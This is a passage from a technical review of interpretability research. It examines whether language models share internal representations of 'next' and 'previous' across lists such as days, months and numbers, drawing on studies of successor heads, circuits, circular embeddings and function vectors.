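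Nobody seems to have repeated the search for previous and next in another family of models. The 2025 study tested only Llama 3.1, and the seven relations that Opiełka and colleagues studied in 2026 include neither. Besides adding these two relations, a retest would need a separate score for order regardless of direction, and marker prompts on which the model can reliably tell the two directions apart.

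The pattern study by Pinier and colleagues comes closest to a retest. The concept heads it found were moderately consistent between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the method can find some consistency for relations that don't depend on word meanings. The contrast between verbal and abstract concepts therefore doesn't fully explain the 2025 result. But these patterns depend on which elements repeat, and a model could recognise them without representing "before" or "after" as a general relation.

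## Circuit evidence for shared representations of order and abstract patterns

Opiełka and colleagues found no single vector that represents "next" in every presentation of the task. Other researchers have traced how models continue familiar lists and found components that do the same job for days, months and numbers. These results can both be right, because a model can use one mechanism to find the next item in many lists without having a vector that represents "next".

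### Heads that turn Monday into Tuesday

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described attention heads that take an item from an ordered list and promote the one after it. They tested each head in isolation. They passed a single token $t$ through the model's input embedding $W_E$ and first multilayer perceptron, applied the matrix $W_{OV}$ with which the head transforms whatever it attends to, and converted the result into a score for every possible output token:

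$$\text{scores}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

A successor head succeeds on more than half of the 294 items in eight lists: numbers, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, letters, abbreviated days and abbreviated months. It succeeds on "Monday", for example, if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The definition is a little generous, since 200 of the items are numbers and a head could qualify on those alone.

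The head studied most closely is in Pythia 1.4B. On each of 64 prompts where the model had to continue a numbered list, this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head. In ordinary text, it also helps to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

The concept RSA score would probably miss a successor head, which stores "next" in its weights and whose output depends on the word it attends to. If it attends to "Monday", it adds the same vector whether the correct answer, given the examples in the prompt, is Tuesday or Sunday. Suppose there are four prompts, whose answers are the items before and after "Monday" and before and after "April". Two pairs of prompts share a relation, two other pairs share a word, and the head's outputs match only when the word is the same. Its concept score on these prompts is −0.5, and over many prompts it would be close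 to zero.

Some other part of the model must determine when to use the successor head, and a signal for "next" would be most useful there. Gould and colleagues mostly tested the head's response to single words, so their results provide little evidence about such a signal.

### Reading an item's position across lists

They also asked whether the model represents an item's position separately from the list it belongs to. If so, the vector for "February" should be a sum of a part for "second" and a part for "month", and one could swap the parts:

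$$p_2 + m_{\text{months}} = \text{February}, \qquad p_2 + m_{\text{days}} = \text{Tuesday}$$

One matrix was trained to extract an item's position and another to extract its list. Combining the position of one item with the list of another gave a vector that decoded to the right item for every pair held out of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each matrix has about four million entries and the held-out pairs came from the same lists as the training data.

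Roman numerals were a better test because the training data did not include them. Combining the position of "II" with the list of "Monday" gave "Tuesday", and every numeral up to XII except I, V and X worked in every list. Those three are also letters, and the method used their alphabet positions of 9, 22 and 24, so combining "I" with the months gave "September".

The transfer was much less reliable when Gould and colleagues passed the combined vectors through the successor head. The head produced the right next item for 90 per cent of pairs from the familiar lists, but only 12.5 per cent of combinations with Roman numerals. Some errors were the right position in the wrong list, such as "fourth" instead of "four". The extracted position part must therefore contain something besides position, or lack something that the head needs.

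A sparse autoencoder yielded ten features for the last digit of an item's position. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "second", "twelve" and "February". A linear classifier trained only on numbers to read this digit was right for 94 of 102 items from other lists, although it got Friday, Saturday and Sunday wrong. This test reveals a shared code for an item's position, and a similar test could reveal whether there is also a shared code for "previous" and "next".

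Changing the digit feature changed the head's output in some lists. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head output "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, but they did not work for days or letters. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed because the head is generally biased towards later items.

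A shared, linear code for position doesn't have to contain a direction for "next". If the ten digit features are perpendicular and of equal length, the step from 2 to 3 and the step from 3 to 4 have a cosine of −0.5, and steps that share no digit have a cosine of 0. If the digits were instead evenly spaced along one line, every step would be the same vector.

### Shared circuits for numbers and months

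Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied the whole path from prompt to answer in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Their prompts placed a sequence among other words. One gave three people's birth months as February, March and April, then stopped just before the month of a fourth. The sequences used numerals, number words and months, all in ascending order.

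To find the circuit for each kind of sequence, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered performance to less than 80 per cent of the original. They measured performance by how strongly the model preferred the next item in the sequence to the last one shown. Several attention heads appeared in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance drops when each of three heads that seem to work one after another is removed.

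| Head | Apparent role | Numerals (%) | Number words (%) | Months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a sequence | 33 | 34 | 73 |
| 7.11 | Carries this information to the last token | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35 | 28 | 43 |

Head 4.4 seems to respond to order itself. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months to each other but not the numerals. Removing the multilayer perceptron in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90 per cent, so Lan and colleagues think most of the calculation of the next item happens there.

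Llama 2 7B has a similar circuit, which also affected sequences of Spanish number words and months. This is good evidence that models reuse components across lists. It is weaker evidence for a shared representation, because one attention head can send a different vector for each list and still be necessary for all of them. Because the experiment included no descending sequences, it can't show whether the shared part distinguishes "next" from "previous" or only detects that the items are in order.

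Longer steps share components too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours by ordinary base-10 addition. The most damaging intervention on 28 neurons involved in addition reduced accuracy from 95 to 3 per cent on sums and from 81 to 15 per cent on months. On this account, the model computes "two months after April" as something like 4 + 2, and a month's number matters more than any relation between months.

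*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes another mechanism for order. When a model has to write a sentence of a given length, the output of three heads in layer 18 grows steadily as the end approaches. These heads track the distance to a target, and a model could do that without being able to name the next item in a list.

### The same task in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether all models continue lists in the same way, as the name "successor head" might suggest. The study compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of its network. On 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, the models gave the correct continuation 76 to 81 per cent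 of the time.

Xu selected five candidate heads in each model by how strongly they attended to the current item, then disabled them by replacing their outputs with an average. For comparison, Xu disabled ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Model | Loss from candidate heads (points) | Mean loss from random heads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
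| OLMoE | 2 | 21 |

In OLMoE, disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 58 points, far more than disabling the candidates. Disabling the same kind of head in Pythia lowered accuracy by 28 points. Xu concludes that the search method transfers between models but the resulting circuit does not.

The comparison for Pythia is not very informative, because the loss from removing random heads had a standard deviation of 30 points. In OLMo, all five candidates were in the first layer, where removing almost any heads damages the processing of the input. Xu chose heads by their attention rather than by whether their weights turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", so the study may have missed the successor heads that Gould and colleagues would have selected. The top candidate in Pythia, for example, gave 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and only 7 per cent to the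 current one. The study does show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its role in a new model.

### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding two days to Monday.

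On such a circle, the direction from one day to the next depends on the day. If the days are equally spaced, the vector from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the vector from Thursday to Friday. Over a whole week, the answers to "next day" and "previous day" are the same seven words, so the answers have the same average vector in both tasks. This is true of any list that wraps around, whatever its shape in the model. A direction for "next" could remain after averaging only if the model also had a separate signal for the task.

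The circle of months may come from how often words occur together in text rather than from knowledge of the months' order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The main patterns in a table of these counts are therefore waves that run around the year, and a sine wave and a cosine wave with a period of 12 months together place the months on a circle. They prove a result of this kind for simple word-embedding models and find that large language models match its predictions. The circle persists even if one removes every sentence in which two months occur together.

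These counts don't record which of two months comes first. They would be the same if the calendar ran backwards, so they explain why January is close to February but not why February comes after it. A model needs another source of direction before it can use the circle to find the next month.

It is also unclear how far the model represents the days as a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model's state along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the state at an early layer changed the output very little near each day and rapidly in between, as though there were seven separate states. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02, although the earlier study had proposed that the space between two days represents the time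 of day. An equally long move away from the curve changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Researchers also disagree about whether models use the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* as evidence that a model can arrange items in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

In an experiment relevant to the search for invariant vectors, the researchers took nearly 50,000 short passages that end in a day of the week and made seven versions of each, one for every day. The activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the circle. When the researchers subtracted the average of each passage's seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23, so most of the variation had come from the passage shifting all seven days together. Prompt formats may shift the representation of a relation in the same way, which is another reason to subtract each format's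 average before comparing across formats.

### Shifting a month by a fixed number

These circles represent items. An August 2026 forum study of Llama 3.2 3B tested whether the function vectors for moving between items also form a circle. It extracted 12 vectors, one for each shift from zero to 11 months. If they lay on a circle, the vector for 11 months would be close to the vector for zero.

The vectors did not form a circle, whether the researchers summed the outputs of causal heads or used the whole hidden state. A component common to all 12 vectors made up 80 to 95 per cent of each one, and the size of the shift changed the vector only slightly. The differences between vectors were 9 to 16 times as large as the differences between two extractions of the same vector, so they weren't just noise. Following Karkada and colleagues, the study attributes this pattern to how often each shift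 occurs in text. People write about the next month much more often than about the month seven months later.

The same study found vectors that produce a neighbouring month whatever the intended shift. The number of different months in each source prompt caused this. To measure the problem, the researchers subtracted how often a vector gave a neighbour of the query month from how often it gave the correct month. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which a neighbour is right or nearly right.

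| Months in the source prompts | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, worst shift | Correct minus neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With fewer months, the model did better when its prompt included the examples, but the vectors did worse. The faulty vectors still passed the usual checks. Vectors extracted from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, slightly higher than with the full set of months, and adding the vector raised average accuracy. However, the vectors failed at all 672 combinations of layer and strength tested.

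In the most extreme set, the answers split almost evenly between the month before and the month after. We would expect this from a signal that encodes order but not direction, a kind of signal the 2025 search could not have found. The forum study covers one model and one family of tasks, and its results for the faulty vectors come from one extraction method, so we can't tell how common such signals are.

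### Roles in a pattern

Patterns of repetition show more clearly that a model can represent something abstract at places other than the last token. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made of random tokens, and asked it to complete a third. It was right 95 per cent of the time. They propose a process with three stages:

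1. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers compare the tokens in each example and mark the final one as an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads in later layers look up which token is the A or the B in the unfinished example.

To separate a token's role from its identity, the researchers compared prompts in which the same token ended an example but played a different role. The last "dog" is an A in "dog cat dog" (ABA) and a B in "cat dog dog" (ABB). If a head represents the role, copying its output from one prompt to the other should switch the model's answer to the other role. A small set of heads had this effect, and disabling the highest-scoring heads of each type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero.

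The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads grouped mainly by role but kept some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues chose these heads by their causal effect before measuring similarity, so they did not select for the similarity they found. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three heads with the same attention, causal and similarity signatures in the first layer of its own model.

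The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. The causal scores for the two types have a correlation of 0.82 across all heads. The outputs of these heads group mainly by role, so heads that drive the answer can also represent something abstract. This counts against a general split between the two functions. The evidence is limited, however, because all the prompts had the same open-ended layout, and function vectors for antonyms also group by relation when the layout stays open-ended.

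Symbol abstraction heads act at the end of each example, while Opiełka and colleagues examined only the last token of the prompt. If a model encodes "before the star" or "after the star" within the examples and passes only the result to the last token, their search would have missed that encoding.

### Hidden rules that switch without warning

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a rule even further from the meanings of words. A model sees nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" and learns from rewards whether to answer "left" or "right" to each. Then all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has learned this rule needs only one mistake to reverse its answers for the other words.

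They trained a linear classifier to recognise which of the two rules was in force from activations for one pair of words, then tested it on another pair. It was 85 per cent accurate in sessions where the model made the switch and 75 per cent accurate in sessions where it did not. The directions separating the two rules were only roughly parallel for different words, scoring 0.50 in the successful sessions on a scale where 1 means perfectly parallel. A classifier can therefore transfer well between words even when their directions are rather different.

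Open models at first switched in only 16 per cent of sessions. Fine-tuning them on other sequences of the same task raised the rate to 76 per cent and made the directions more parallel. Training that directly made the directions more parallel raised the rate to 43 per cent, which suggests that parallel directions help the model infer the rule. But this training also used labels for the rule, the response and the outcome, so it may have taught the model something else about the task.

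### When a different extraction finds the relation

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) gives a clear example of how a search can miss something that a model represents. It defines a concept vector as the average activation on texts about a concept minus the average over all concepts, whereas Opiełka and colleagues use a sum of heads.

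Every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. If the vectors captured this relation, texts about abelian groups should score higher on the vector for "group" than texts about groups score on the vector for "abelian group". Across 520 such pairs in four models, the difference was in the expected direction only 54 to 59 per cent of the time, which is not reliably above chance. The vectors did reflect how closely two concepts are related, but not which one is more general. The counts behind the circle of months have much the same limitation, since they reflect distance but not direction.

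The vectors also failed to separate objects that belong to a structure from objects that don't. A randomly chosen member scored above a non-member 44 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. But the models did represent membership. A linear classifier trained on statements about other structures distinguished true statements from near misses with a score of 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model, where chance is 0.5.

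Gangloff then changed the texts, the token and the baseline. Gangloff computed the new vector at the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", subtracting the average for non-members from the average for members. The score rose to between 0.82 and 0.89 on questions about objects not used to build the vector. The recovery was only partial, since the new vectors got at most two of six especially close comparisons right on ordinary texts about the objects. The samples were also small, with 118 questions in all.

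"Previous" and "next" differ in a similar way, because they link the same pairs of items in opposite directions. The 2025 search used each head's full output at one position, without subtracting a baseline. Gangloff's result makes that search's failure less informative about what the model represents, though it does not show that a better search would succeed.

### Which findings conflict with the 2025 result

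A study would contradict the measurement only if it found a head in Llama 3.1 whose output at the last token separates "next" from "previous" in both lists and marker sequences. None of these studies looked for one. Most of them could conflict only with Opiełka and colleagues' explanation of the measurement, which is that models handle familiar lists without a general concept of "next".

| Finding | What is shared | Bearing on the 2025 result |
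|---|---|---|
| Successor heads | The operation "next", stored in weights | Conflicts with a separate strategy for each list |
| Circuits for numbers and months | Components that continue ascending sequences | Conflicts in the same way, but without testing "previous" |
| Position features | An item's place in its list | Concerns items, not the relation |
| Circles of days and months | How close items are within one list | Concerns items, not the relation |
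| Month-shifting vectors | Mostly a signal common to every shift | Suggests a signal for order that the search would miss |
| Symbol abstraction heads | A token's role in a pattern | Conflicts with a general lack of abstraction, but not with the result on "next" |
| Hidden rules | Which rule is in force | Same as for symbol abstraction heads |

In Shan's experiment, the difference between "previous" and "next" carried over from numbers to letters. This result comes closer to a direct conflict than anything in the table because it concerns the contrast between the two relations. But like the work on successor heads, the experiment covers only memorised lists and not the marker task.

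One could test whether the two tasks share a mechanism by finding and disabling the successor heads in Llama 3.1 70B. If accuracy fell for days, months and numbers but not for markers, the model would be using one mechanism for "next" in lists and another for markers, and the 2025 study would have tested for a single vector where the model has two relations. If accuracy fell on both, the model would have a more general mechanism that RSA did not detect. The marker prompts would first have to be easy enough for the model to answer reliably.
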